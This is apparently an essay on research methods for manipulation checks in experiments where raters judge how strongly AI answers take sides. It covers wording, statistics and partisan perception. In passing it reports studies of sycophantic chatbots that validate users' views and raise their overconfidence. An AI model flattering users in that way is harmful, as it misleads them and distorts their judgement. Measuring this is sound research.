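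A difference on one of the extra questions is harder to interpret than no difference. In the table, raters judged level 4 to sound 1.9 points more certain than level 0. The researcher may have left more certain wording in the text, a confound that another rewrite could remove. Or raters may have inferred certainty because the answer took a side. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe such inferences in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. For example, telling people that a country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about where it is.

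How people perceive one trait of an AI system can affect how they perceive another. In a check for *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), participants identified whether a chatbot's attitude was optimistic much more reliably than how much authority it was meant to convey. The paper suggests that an optimistic tone may sound confident and so mask submissive wording. If a stronger stance makes an answer seem more certain, any effect of that perceived certainty on the score is part of the effect of taking a side. Adjusting for perceived certainty would then remove some of what the researcher wants to measure.

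Fayant and colleagues object to extra questions because no researcher can think of every alternative explanation and ask about it. This is true and calls for caution about the conclusion, but it doesn't justify leaving out the most likely alternatives. Trafimow accepts that measuring a rival cause can be worthwhile, but he would call it a test of an alternative explanation, not a manipulation check. A more serious problem is that level 4 has to leave out arguments that level 0 includes, so it will probably seem less thorough. Asking raters about thoroughness would reveal the difference but wouldn't show whether they disliked the commitment or the omission of arguments.

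Fayant and colleagues would prefer that researchers test a hypothesis with several different manipulations. Several writers could each produce a ladder on the voting age, and others could write ladders on rent control or nuclear power. If scores fell at the committed end of every ladder, one rude or clumsy text could not be the reason. Fayant and colleagues worry that passing a check makes researchers feel they can skip this work. But researchers who omit checks don't necessarily do the work either. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* cites a review by Chester and Lasko of 348 manipulations in a leading social psychology journal. For 48% of them, the articles offered no pilot test, check or citation to show that the manipulation worked.

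### A question is also an event

The psychological argument against in-study checks would apply even if raters' replies showed exactly what they saw. Hauser and colleagues point out that a check, though meant as a measurement, is also a new event for participants, who may wonder why it is there. For example, a rater who has just read an answer about the voting age must consider how strong a position it took before judging its quality.

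Asking raters about stance strength could change their quality scores. A rater who had barely noticed that a level 4 answer was one-sided might mark it down for that, which would amplify the effect of stance strength. Another might suspect that the study is about bias and try to ignore the answer's position when scoring, which would weaken the effect. The question might also change what "quality" means to raters, so that they judge balance instead of clarity. These changes could differ between levels, because a question about strength is more likely to seem pointed after a committed answer than after a balanced one.

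When everyone in a study answers the same questions in the same order, the researcher can't tell which of these happened. Hauser and colleagues recommend comparing raters who get the check with raters who don't, or varying whether the check comes before or after the outcome question. Researchers rarely do either. Of the 614 articles Hauser and colleagues reviewed, 204 included a check, and 180 of those used a verbal check and never varied its position.

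When each rater scores only one answer, asking for the quality score first keeps the check from influencing it, although raters may have forgotten their first impression by the time they reach the check. When raters score several answers in a row, the check on the first answer still comes before the second score and can influence it. The confounding checks that supporters recommend make this worse, because raters who have answered questions about strength, politeness, accuracy and certainty have in effect been given a list of things to look for in the next answer.

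Adding a check can also complicate a replication. If the original study did not ask about stance strength and the replication does, a different result could come from the extra question. Hauser and colleagues object to including a check automatically, on the assumption that it does not affect what follows. They still see a use for checks, but would often prefer to move them to a pilot study. Experiments on reactivity can test whether a check affects later responses.

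## What the check question should ask

For the strength check in the voting-age study, raters score how strong a position the answer took, from 0 to 10. Other studies of AI answers have used different questions for similar purposes. The choice of question determines which mistakes a check can reveal, and some common wordings are better measures of how much raters liked an answer than of what they saw in it.

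### Five forms of question

Wu and colleagues gave participants two options for the side the AI had taken. Here, the question could be "Did the answer favour lowering the voting age or keeping it at 18?" The replies show whether raters got the direction right. They also give a little information about strength, since a slight preference is easier to miss than a firm one. The share of raters replying "lowering" might be 52% at level 0, 83% at level 1 and 98% at each of levels 2, 3 and 4. The question would then distinguish the lower levels but not the top three, even if raters thought those three answers differed greatly in strength.

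At level 0 neither option is right, so raters have to guess. Adding a "neither" option solves this, and adding "I'm not sure" separates raters who saw a balanced answer from those who forgot what they saw. *The Bots of Persuasion* counted "I am not sure" as a wrong reply in its check. That is reasonable when the question has a right answer, but no reply on a strength scale is wrong, so researchers should report the share of unsure raters separately.

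Some questions refer to the rater's own opinion. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot mostly agreed or disagreed with their views, which suits an experiment that varies agreement but not a strength ladder. Supporters of votes at 16 will say that level 4 agrees with them and opponents will say that it disagrees, so with equal numbers of each, the average may be the same at every level. Even among supporters, the replies may not rise steadily. Someone who mildly favours votes at 16 could feel that level 2 matches her views and that level 4, which gives no credit to the other side's case, does not.

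A two-ended scale runs from strongly one side to strongly the other and records direction and strength together. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* uses a five-point scale of this kind, from strong left-wing bias to strong right-wing bias, though its question is about ChatGPT in general and not a particular answer. Five points are too few for the voting-age ladder, because its five answers all lean the same way or not at all. Raters would have only the midpoint and the two points on one side to describe five levels.

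With a two-ended scale, researchers can spot raters who mistake which side an answer takes. Suppose that 10% of those who read level 4 think it was a fierce defence of keeping the voting age at 18. On a scale from 0 to 10 for strength alone, they reply 8 or 9 like everyone else, and nobody notices the mistake. On a scale from −5 to 5, they reply about −4 while the others reply about 4, and the average drops to 3.2. Someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that raters saw a milder answer, but the negative replies are easy to count.

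The midpoint of a two-ended scale is ambiguous, since raters may use it for an even-handed answer, a refusal or their own uncertainty. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* instead used two separate seven-point items, one on whether a teammate "was supportive" and one on whether it "was contrarian". In the voting-age study, raters could separately judge how much of a case the answer made for lowering the voting age and how much of a case it made for keeping it at 18. An even-handed answer might get 6 out of 10 on both questions and a refusal 0 on both. However, a long or thorough answer makes more of a case for whatever it favours, so the scores would depend on length and argument quality as well as stance.

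A one-ended strength scale, like the researcher's original question, uses its whole range to measure strength, the property that the ladder varies. It can't detect when a rater has mistaken which side the answer took, so it also needs a question about side. Asking "How far did the answer go toward one side?" avoids the word "strong", which raters may take to mean "convincing".

In a side-by-side comparison, the rater reads two answers and picks the one that goes further toward a side. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes similar research, in which 10,007 Americans compared AI models for partisan slant. Comparisons are sensitive to small differences, and it doesn't matter if one rater's 5 is another rater's 7. They can also be used to estimate how far apart the answers are. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for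 such data, assumes that the distance between two items equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If 75% of raters say that level 3 goes further than level 2, the odds are 3 to 1 and the distance is 1.1. If 90% say that level 4 goes further than level 3, the odds are 9 to 1 and the distance is 2.2, twice as large.

A difference that 85% of people can spot when they see both texts may go unnoticed by the raters in the main study, who see only one. Side-by-side comparisons can therefore show that the levels of stance strength are in the right order, but not that the raters who gave the quality scores noticed the difference between them.

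### Readings and verdicts

Raters can answer "How far did the answer go toward one side?" by reading the text, but to answer "Was the answer biased?" they must also judge whether it went further than it should have. A rater who thinks there is no good argument for keeping the voting age at 18 can see that level 4 is fully committed and still call it unbiased because she thinks it is correct. She may even call level 0 biased for treating a bad case as equal to a good one. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues made this complaint about a balanced answer on school vouchers, writing that there "are not two sides of this coin".

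*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the same tendency on a larger scale, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants judged chatbots unbiased if the chatbots validated their political views, and highly biased if the chatbots challenged those views. The experimenters attribute the agreeable chatbots' effect on attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, so those chatbots were hardly neutral. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of participants who had used a sycophantic AI described it as objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% of those who had used a non-sycophantic one, and the difference was not significant. This evidence is weaker because few people in either group raised the subject, but it gives no sign that raters reliably call a one-sided answer biased.

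Asking whether an answer is "fair" has the same problem. Stray and colleagues compared how people rated an answer written from their own side's perspective with how they rated a balanced one. Agreement that the answer was fair differed by no more than about 2% on average. A researcher who used fairness to check stance strength would have concluded that raters could barely tell an argument for one side from a summary of both.

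Asking how "extreme" an answer is causes a different confusion, because people judge extremeness against the range of opinions they consider normal. An answer that calmly recommends lowering the voting age to 14 and concedes a good deal to the other side may seem more extreme than one that insists on keeping it at 18 and concedes nothing. The question would then measure both how committed the answer is and how unusual its policy is, although the ladder holds the policy constant.

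### A scale for perceived sycophancy

Yu and Rau developed the most thorough check of a five-level stance scale among these studies, and their questions mix descriptions of the response with judgments of it. Participants read descriptions of conflicts, each with an AI response at one of five levels. A critical response challenged the user's perspective, a neutral one neither supported nor opposed it, and an affirmative one gave limited, polite support. A sycophantic response took the user's side and praised them, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorified their perspective. Participants used seven-point scales to rate each response on the six statements about sycophancy and on trust, competence and warmth.

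Replies to the six statements were very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and usually falls between 0 and 1, was .94, which implies an average correlation of about .72 between any two statements. Perceived sycophancy also differed greatly between levels, with F(4, 9009) = 749. The F statistic compares the variation between the levels' average ratings with the variation the levels do not explain, and chance alone would produce a value near 1. A rough conversion suggests that the level accounted for about a quarter of the variation in perceived sycophancy.

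It is less clear what the scale measures. "The AI's response aligned with my point of view" is close to a plain description of the response. "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective" adds a judgment that the validation was excessive, so a participant who felt that she deserved all the praise should disagree with it, however effusive the response. Agreeing that the praise "felt performative or exaggerated" is a criticism of its sincerity. A high alpha shows that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. It would be just as high if all six measured irritation, so it can't settle whether such items measure strength or disapproval.

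The pattern of trust rules out the simplest version of this worry, that the six statements measured only disapproval. Trust peaked at the neutral or affirmative level, while perceived sycophancy rose throughout. If the statements had measured only disapproval, the sycophancy ratings should have fallen over the lower part of the ladder, where trust was rising. So the scale measures at least some of the difference in validation. At the upper end, however, validation and disapproval increase together, and the scale can't separate them where the drop in trust needs explaining.

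A second scale separates the two kinds of item. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation between a user, "A", and a chatbot, "B", which had been instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. Three of the scale's items concern agreement, such as "Supported A's viewpoint" and the reverse-scored "Disagreed with A's points". Three others concern what the researchers call obsequiousness, such as "Showed excessive flattery". They also quote a line from the Collins dictionary, "if you describe someone as sycophantic, you disapprove of them".

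The results below come from their second and third studies, which had 291 and 295 participants. The middle column gives the difference between the two chatbots in standard deviations.

| Items | Difference between chatbots (second study) | Correlation with trust (second study, third study) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2.17 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.85 | −.26, −.34 |

The agreement items were unrelated to trust and distinguished the chatbots at least as well as the obsequiousness items, so their plainer wording did not reduce sensitivity. Wording isn't necessarily the only reason the two sets of items correlate differently with trust, since flattery may reduce trust in a way that agreement does not. A correlation near zero could also hide a rise and fall like the one Yu and Rau found. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether agreement affects trust should measure agreement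 with items that aren't worded as complaints about it.

### Why a bias question can't replace a strength check

The study by Stray and colleagues shows how far verdicts overlap with one another. Each participant read four AI answers on different political issues and rated every answer on seven statements, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Five of the statements concerned the answer:

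- The AI had done a good job of summarizing the issue.
- The participant approved of the answer.
- The answer was biased against the participant's view.
- It was fair.
- It included the participant's view.

The remaining two statements were about whether the participant could trust the AI itself and would use it again. Stray and colleagues reversed the scores for the bias statement, so that a high number meant little bias. All the correlations between statements were then positive and moderate to strong. They conclude that the statements measure a single underlying attitude, and point to research on news credibility in which ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness were also correlated.

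This suited their purpose, because the choice of question hardly affected their findings, but it is a serious problem for a strength check. If "biased" and "approve" largely measure the same attitude, asking about bias is close to asking for the quality score twice. Approval also depended heavily on the rater's side of the issue. Answers written from the conservative perspective averaged 0.74 out of 1 among people on the conservative side and 0.48 among those on the liberal side, although both groups read the same texts.

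Suppose the researcher in the voting-age study uses "This answer was biased" as the check. If the quality score falls as the answers become more committed, the bias ratings will tend to rise, and the check will pass. It would also pass if the level 4 answers were merely rude and raters called them biased out of annoyance. A check is most useful when the quality score stays flat, but the bias ratings will then tend to stay flat too, and the researcher will conclude that raters did not notice the difference between the levels. They may have noticed it and not minded, which would be an interesting finding.

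The bias statement had the weakest correlations of the seven. Stray and colleagues attribute this to its reversed direction, which makes a statement harder to process. Bias may also be a partly separate judgement, in which case the statement contains some information of its own. It would still be a poor measure of strength because it refers to bias "against my view", so as the ladder rises, opponents of votes at 16 should agree with it more and supporters less. Stray and colleagues also used it as an attention check, since someone who agrees with every statement on the page probably isn't reading. A researcher studying stance strength should be careful about copying this, because a rater can consistently approve of an answer for its clarity and honesty while thinking that it is biased against her.

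Bias, fairness and trust are still worth measuring as outcomes, but the analysis should not treat them as evidence that the manipulation worked.

### Model wordings

The following questions ask only how raters read the answers. The last two are for studies of sycophancy like Naveed and Fain's, in which the assistants differed most in whether they gave in when a user insisted on a wrong answer.

| Purpose | Question | Replies |
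|---|---|---|
| Side | Which did the answer favour? | Lowering the voting age to 16; keeping it at 18; neither; I'm not sure |
| Strength, if all the answers lean one way | How far did the answer go toward one side? | 0 = took neither side; 5 = took a side but gave real weight to the other; 10 = took a side and gave no weight to the other |
| Position, if answers lean both ways | Where did the answer come down on the voting age? | −5 = keep it at 18, with no weight given to the other side; 0 = took neither side; 5 = lower it to 16, with no weight given to the other side; separately, I'm not sure |
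| Agreement | When you gave an opinion, how often did the assistant agree with it? | Never; less than half the time; about half the time; more than half the time; always |
| Giving way | When you disagreed with the assistant, how often did it change its position? | The same five replies, plus: I never disagreed with it |

A short instruction can precede the strength question: "Please leave aside whether you agree with the answer and how good its arguments were." Some raters will still let those things affect their ratings, but the instruction clarifies what the researcher means. Every rater should get the strength question, even those who just answered "neither" to the side question. A rater who answers "neither" and then rates the strength as 9 has misunderstood something, and the researcher would want to know how often that happens.

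The labels define the numbers, so that one rater's 5 is more comparable with another's. Labelling only the ends and the middle leaves raters to place the other answers by their own impression, which is what the check is supposed to measure. If every level of the ladder had a label, from "took neither side" through "leaned slightly to one side" and so on, the labels would nearly repeat the opening sentences of the five answers. Raters could then reply correctly by matching phrases, which would turn the strength check into another factual check.

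### Testing each step of the ladder

A well-worded question can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the researcher analyses the replies badly. Suppose the average perceived strength for levels 0 to 4 is 0.8, 2.1, 4.9, 5.2 and 8.3, with 200 raters per level and a standard deviation of 2 points within each level. The usual overall test gives F(4, 995) = 428, far beyond the threshold for significance. Many articles would report only this result.

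A significant overall test shows only that the five averages are not all equal, and one unusual level is enough for that. Averages of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 would produce F = 10, which is also highly significant. Testing for a rising trend is not much better. Here perceived strength rises by about 1.81 points per level, and it would still rise by 1.78 if the averages for levels 2 and 3 were swapped, which would put the levels in the wrong order.

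*The Bots of Persuasion* reports a similar result from its check. Intended and perceived personality were significantly associated for each of the three traits that the experimenters varied, but participants judged two of them, authority and reasoning, less accurately in some combinations of traits.

To find out whether raters could tell neighbouring levels apart, the researcher has to compare each level with the next.

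| Step | Difference in perceived strength (95% confidence interval) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.7) | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 2.8 (2.4 to 3.2) | 1.40 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | 0.15 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.1 (2.7 to 3.5) | 1.55 |

Each interval is the difference plus or minus about 0.4, which is 1.96 times the standard error. The standard error is 2 × √(2/200) = 0.2. The step from level 2 to level 3 is not significant (p = 0.13), but the other three steps clearly are.

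Running four tests increases the chance that at least one will be significant by luck. The Holm method, which Naveed and Fain used to compare their assistants, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A researcher who calls the ladder a success only if all four steps are significant doesn't need the correction, since one lucky result can't produce a false success. But if each step has an 80% chance of reaching significance, all four will do so only about 40% of the time.

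A step can also be statistically significant but too small. Four equal steps from 0.8 to 8.3 would be about 1.9 points each, so the researcher might decide in advance that a step of less than 1 point, about half that size, is too small. The entire interval for the step from level 2 to level 3 is below 1, so the data show that the step is too small. With 50 raters per level, the interval would run from −0.5 to 1.1, and the researcher could not tell whether the levels were too close together or the sample was too small. The step from level 0 to level 1 is less clear. Its interval starts at 0.9, so the step is above zero but may fall slightly short of 1 point.

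Yu and Rau conclude that their five levels represent distinguishable degrees of sycophancy. They cite the overall test, a clear upward trend, and differences between low and high levels, particularly between the critical or neutral responses and the two sycophantic ones. This evidence does not show that participants could tell a sycophantic response from a hyper-sycophantic one.

### False plateaus

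Unequal steps matter because researchers usually plot scores against evenly spaced intended levels. Suppose the quality score starts at 5 and falls by 0.2 for each point of perceived strength.

| Intended level | Average perceived strength | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 3.3 |

When the average score is plotted against intended level, it falls, stays flat between levels 2 and 3, and then falls again. The plateau appears because raters saw almost no increase in strength between those two levels, and they penalized every increase they did see. When the same scores are plotted against average perceived strength, the five points lie on a straight line. A researcher who saw only the first plot might wrongly conclude that once an answer has taken a side, people don't care how much it concedes to the other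 until it concedes nothing. A developer might wrongly conclude that a chatbot could safely move from level 2 to level 3.

The second plot uses the average for each level, so it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact, but it can't show that perceived strength caused the fall. It can show whether a flat stretch needs an explanation. If perceived strength had risen from 4.9 to 6.7 between levels 2 and 3 while the quality score stayed at 4.0, the flat stretch would be a finding about how people judge AI answers.

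Ratings on the check question can also level off near the top of the scale. If raters already give level 3 an average of 9.6 out of 10, they have little room to rate level 4 higher, even if it strikes them as much more committed. Showing raters both answers side by side would help. If nearly all of them say level 4 is more committed, the scale may be hiding the difference.

Naveed and Fain found similar ratings for the baseline, soft and hard sycophantic assistants, but this may be a false plateau, because their benchmarks suggest that the three were not always in the intended order. In 94.7% of comparisons that were not ties, the baseline gave more positive feedback when the user said they really liked a piece of work than when they made no such remark. The figure was 91.6% for the soft assistant and 90.4% for the hard one. In conversations where participants mainly wanted encouragement,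 the three assistants may have seemed equally sycophantic.

Uneven steps between levels can make a curve look flatter or steeper, but they can't reverse its direction as long as perceived strength keeps rising. Yu and Rau report an especially large rise in perceived sycophancy between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, which is also where trust began to fall. The size of that step may make the fall look more sudden, but it can't explain why trust went from rising to falling.

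In the voting-age study, the researcher could treat levels 2 and 3 as a single level, preferably under a rule written before the data came in. Raters would still be grouped only by the text they were randomly assigned, so the comparison with the other levels would still be randomized. The study would then have four distinguishable levels, but it could not compare "the objections have real weight" with "the objections to doing so are weak".

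## How the rater's own position affects perceived strength

Two people can read the level 2 answer attentively and still disagree about how strong its stance is. The answer recommends lowering the voting age to 16 but grants that the objections have real weight. A campaigner for votes at 16 may find this a lukewarm endorsement that concedes too much, while someone who thinks the idea absurd may find it thoroughly one-sided, with the objections mentioned only for show. Both would pass an attention check and correctly identify which side the answer takes on a factual check. Their replies to the strength check differ because each judges the answer relative to their own position, and averaging over all raters hides this difference.

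### Assimilation and contrast

Psychologists developed an account of such disagreements in the 1950s, starting from experiments on physical judgement. In these experiments, people judge a weight, for example, against a reference weight, or anchor, that the experimenter supplies. On a controversial issue, a person's own position acts as the anchor. Roger Nebergall describes two effects in a chapter of Sereno and Mortensen's *Foundations of Communications Theory* (1970). People judge positions close to their own to be closer than they are (assimilation) and distant positions to be further away than they are (contrast).

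Sherif recounts the main experiments, which he ran with Carl Hovland and others, in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*. The first, published in 1952 and 1953, used 300 students, about a third of them Black. They sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans, ranging from clearly favourable to clearly hostile, in two sessions about two weeks apart. In one session they had to use 11 categories, and in the other they could use any number they liked.

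Students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements into the end categories. They mostly displaced neutral statements, usually toward the end opposite their own stand, and did not displace sharply worded ones this way. When the same students could choose the number of categories, they used only three or four and put even more statements at the end they rejected. Sherif thinks careless sorting is very unlikely to explain the pattern, because the students had not known there would be a second session.

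In 1957 Hovland, Harvey and Sherif published an experiment that used persuasive messages about the prohibition of alcohol in Oklahoma. According to Jackman and Sherif in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, Oklahoma was then the only US state with a complete ban on making and selling spirits. People with moderate views and people with extreme views judged a fairly moderate message differently. Sherif's explanation is that people who can accept a position close to the message's tend to see the message as nearer to their own view than it is, while people who can accept only positions further away see it as more opposed to their view than it is and are irritated by it.

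These limits vary even among people who favour the same position. Before the 1956 presidential election, Sherif gave 406 students nine statements graded by strength in both directions, from "absolutely essential" to elect the Republicans, through hard to decide, to "absolutely essential" to elect the Democrats. The students marked the statements they could accept and those they found objectionable. The great majority of students with extreme positions objected to more statements than they accepted, while moderates showed no such marked tendency.

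On the voting-age ladder, assimilation and contrast could change how far apart raters perceive the levels to be, as well as where they place each one. A firm opponent might treat levels 2, 3 and 4 as the same objectionable answer, and a firm supporter might think level 0 leans toward keeping the voting age at 18. The sorting experiments are only a rough guide to the size of these effects, because the students in them compared more than a hundred short statements, while each rater in the voting-age study reads one answer of about 150 words.

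Raters must also have some stake in an issue for their own position to affect how strong a message seems. In Cohen's (1971) *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*, separate groups rated the direction and intensity of twenty messages in which members of a fictional drama club described one another. Ratings from people who read the messages in context, read them out of context or watched them on video correlated very highly, and people differed little about any one message. None of them had any reason to care about the drama club. A single average per level may be enough for a ladder of stance strengths on a question to which raters are equally indifferent, but researchers who study contested political issues can't assume that indifference.

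### The hostile media experiment

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, found that opposing groups could disagree even about which side a report favoured. In 1982 militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, and American network news discussed how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of this coverage. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral.

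| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers whom the coverage would make more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

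Each side thought the coverage was biased against it. Vallone and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the two sides agree about what a programme contains but apply different standards of fairness. In the second, they perceive or remember different content, as each side's estimates of favourable and unfavourable references suggest.

Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences in perceived content and found that the two sides still disagreed about bias. They concluded that both mechanisms were at work, but the adjustment is not decisive, because the students' noisy estimates of the content capture only part of the difference in what they perceived.

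The second mechanism is harder to deal with in a strength check. A researcher can reduce the influence of the first by asking how far an answer went toward one side instead of whether it was biased. But asking for the share of favourable references is also a descriptive question, and supporters' and opponents' estimates differed by 26 percentage points, so careful wording will not make the two groups give the same replies.

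The researcher also cannot treat the undecided raters' replies as the correct ones. In the Beirut study, the neutral students were closer to the pro-Israeli students on every question, but Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding that the pro-Israeli side was right about the coverage. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so people who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realizing it. Also, only the less knowledgeable neutral students saw a bias against Israel, while the more knowledgeable ones gave ratings midway between the two sides.

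The effect does not always appear. After the 1980 election but before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the election. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of the participants felt strongly about either candidate.

Later experiments have nevertheless repeatedly found that opposing groups rate the same material differently. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 such results from 23 studies. The groups' average ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93), and several tests gave no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the figure. On a strength check with a standard deviation of 2 points, that gap would be about 1.3 points, which is larger than many of the differences between adjacent levels of stance strength. The gap on a well-worded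 strength check is probably smaller, because these studies asked about bias, which allowed both mechanisms to operate.

It is less certain who shows the effect most. An earlier meta-analysis found a larger effect among people more involved with the issue, as the Carter and Reagan studies would suggest, but Krismer found no significant difference.

Krismer also distinguishes two forms of the effect, and a strength ladder could produce both. In the absolute form, each side thinks that neutral material favours the other, which could happen at level 0. In the relative form, both groups recognize which side the material favours, but the group it opposes thinks it favours that side more strongly than the other group does. This form is more likely at levels 2 to 4.

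### Perceived slant in AI answers

American partisans show something like the relative form when they judge AI answers. The Polarization Research Lab describes a comparison in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 judgements on pairs of answers without seeing the models' names.

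Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats perceived one in models from seven.

The agreement on direction is good evidence that the judgements reflect something in the answers. If people had placed each answer on the opposing side, as the students did with the Beirut coverage, Democrats would have called the same answers right-leaning. One answer from an Alibaba model that people saw as left-leaning argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The disagreement about degree is harder to interpret. Republicans may have exaggerated the slant,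 or Democrats may have overlooked some of it because they shared the views expressed, and the judgements alone can't show which.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to be neutral and had people judge the new answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab, this instruction reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans. The original and neutral answers are in effect two levels of stance strength, and Republicans perceived a larger difference between them than Democrats did. If another experiment made the same change and it raised Republicans' quality scores more than Democrats', Republicans might care more about neutrality, or they might have perceived a larger change.

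### Checking the ladder for each group

A researcher who wants to examine the ladder group by group has to ask raters for their position before showing them any answer. AI answers can change people's opinions, as they did in Wu and colleagues' study. If raters were asked afterwards, some undecided raters persuaded by the level 4 answer would count as supporters, while similar raters who had read the level 0 answer would still count as undecided. Random assignment would then no longer make the supporters at the two levels comparable. Party membership is a poor substitute for asking, since people often disagree with their party about a particular policy.

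The check's position question, "Where do you come down on the voting age?", also works well here, with answers on a scale from −5 (keep it at 18) to 5 (lower it to 16). The researcher could decide in advance to classify people at −2 or below as opponents, people at 2 or above as supporters, and the rest as undecided.

A question about how much the issue matters to the rater would be useful, because the undecided are a mixed group. Nebergall reports that people who choose the middle position tend to be either unconcerned and tolerant of most views, or opposed to both extremes. The second group behaves more like partisans and may react to level 4 much as opponents do.

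Suppose that each level of the voting-age study has 100 supporters, 60 opponents and 40 undecided raters. They rate the answer's stance on the same scale from −5 to 5. The averages below are invented.

| Level | All raters | Supporters | Undecided | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
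| 4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Averaged over all raters, perceived strength rises by 1.1 points at each of the four steps. But opponents place levels 2, 3 and 4 at almost the same point, while supporters perceive their largest steps between those levels. The even steps in the overall average depend on this sample's mix of raters. If half the raters were opponents and 30% were supporters, the same group averages would give steps of 1.3, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8.

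Supporters think the balanced answer (level 0) leans slightly toward 18, and opponents think it leans toward 16. A one-ended strength scale would have hidden this disagreement.

A constant difference between the groups would do less harm. If opponents placed every answer 1 point higher than supporters did, each step would be the same size in both groups and the ladder would work for both. The researcher therefore needs to compare the size of each step between groups. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group and level, the step from level 2 to level 3 is 1.6 points for supporters (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.0) and 0.1 for opponents (−0.4 to 0.6). The step is 1.5 points smaller for opponents (0.8 to 2.2).

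A step can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even when it is the same size in both, because one group is smaller. Testing whether the groups differ requires comparing their step sizes directly, which takes a large sample. With these numbers, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two steps only if the difference is about 1 point, nearly as large as the average step. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence that supporters and opponents perceive the ladder alike.

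Opponents may also have reached the end of the scale. A side-by-side comparison of levels 2 and 4 could show whether they did. Sherif mentions that participants often complained, without being asked, that his scale did not extend far enough or was too extensive for their purposes.

If opponents perceive little difference in stance strength between some levels, their quality scores can level off for that reason alone, and check averages for all raters would not reveal the problem. Suppose opponents' average quality score falls from 4.4 at level 0 to 3.5 at level 2 and then stays at 3.5. They may not care how much an answer concedes to their side, or they may have barely noticed the concessions. A developer can't learn from the study whether opponents would welcome concessions they did notice.

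### Error or experience

Opponents place level 2 at 4.3, and supporters place it at 1.3. Whether this difference is an error in the check depends on what the researcher wants to know.

When a research question is about the text itself, such as whether a new version of a chatbot takes weaker positions than the old one, any influence of the raters' own views is error. The developer can limit this error by giving supporters and opponents equal weight, so that the result doesn't depend on who signed up, and by relying on comparisons between answers. Both groups in the table place level 2 above level 1, although they disagree about where either belongs. Averaging the two groups' ratings won't necessarily give the text's true position, because their errors may not be equal and opposite.

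Other questions concern the rater's experience, such as whether people give lower scores to answers that strike them as one-sided. For these questions, 4.3 is the right figure for opponents, assuming they reported what they perceived. Statistically removing the influence of their views would produce a figure that describes an impression nobody had. The researcher should keep the groups separate and relate each group's scores to the steps in strength that group perceived.

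Hall suggests that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust the models so that more people trust them. Perceived slant is the right measure for that purpose, even where it depends on the user's party, but it does not show that an answer is inaccurate or omits something important. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that an answer people think is neutral may be factually wrong and that a correct answer may not seem neutral.

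Sherif argues that when people place a statement about an issue they care about, they also evaluate it, and that judgement and motivation are inextricable. He would therefore have doubted that raters can judge the strength of an answer's stance separately from their own view of the issue. This seems too pessimistic about clear-cut statements, which his own participants did not displace. But the doubt is reasonable for level 1, where "a slight edge" leaves raters plenty of room to interpret.

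A rater may also see that an answer is mild but call it extreme out of loyalty to a cause, so that the rating describes neither the text nor the rater's perception of it. Older research on conformity raised a similar problem. *Verbal report and judgment of an unstructured stimulus* discusses whether people who change their reports under social influence see things differently or only want to seem agreeable, and cites studies in which reports differed from perceptions. Vallone and colleagues likewise note that partisans sometimes complain of bias hoping to get better coverage.

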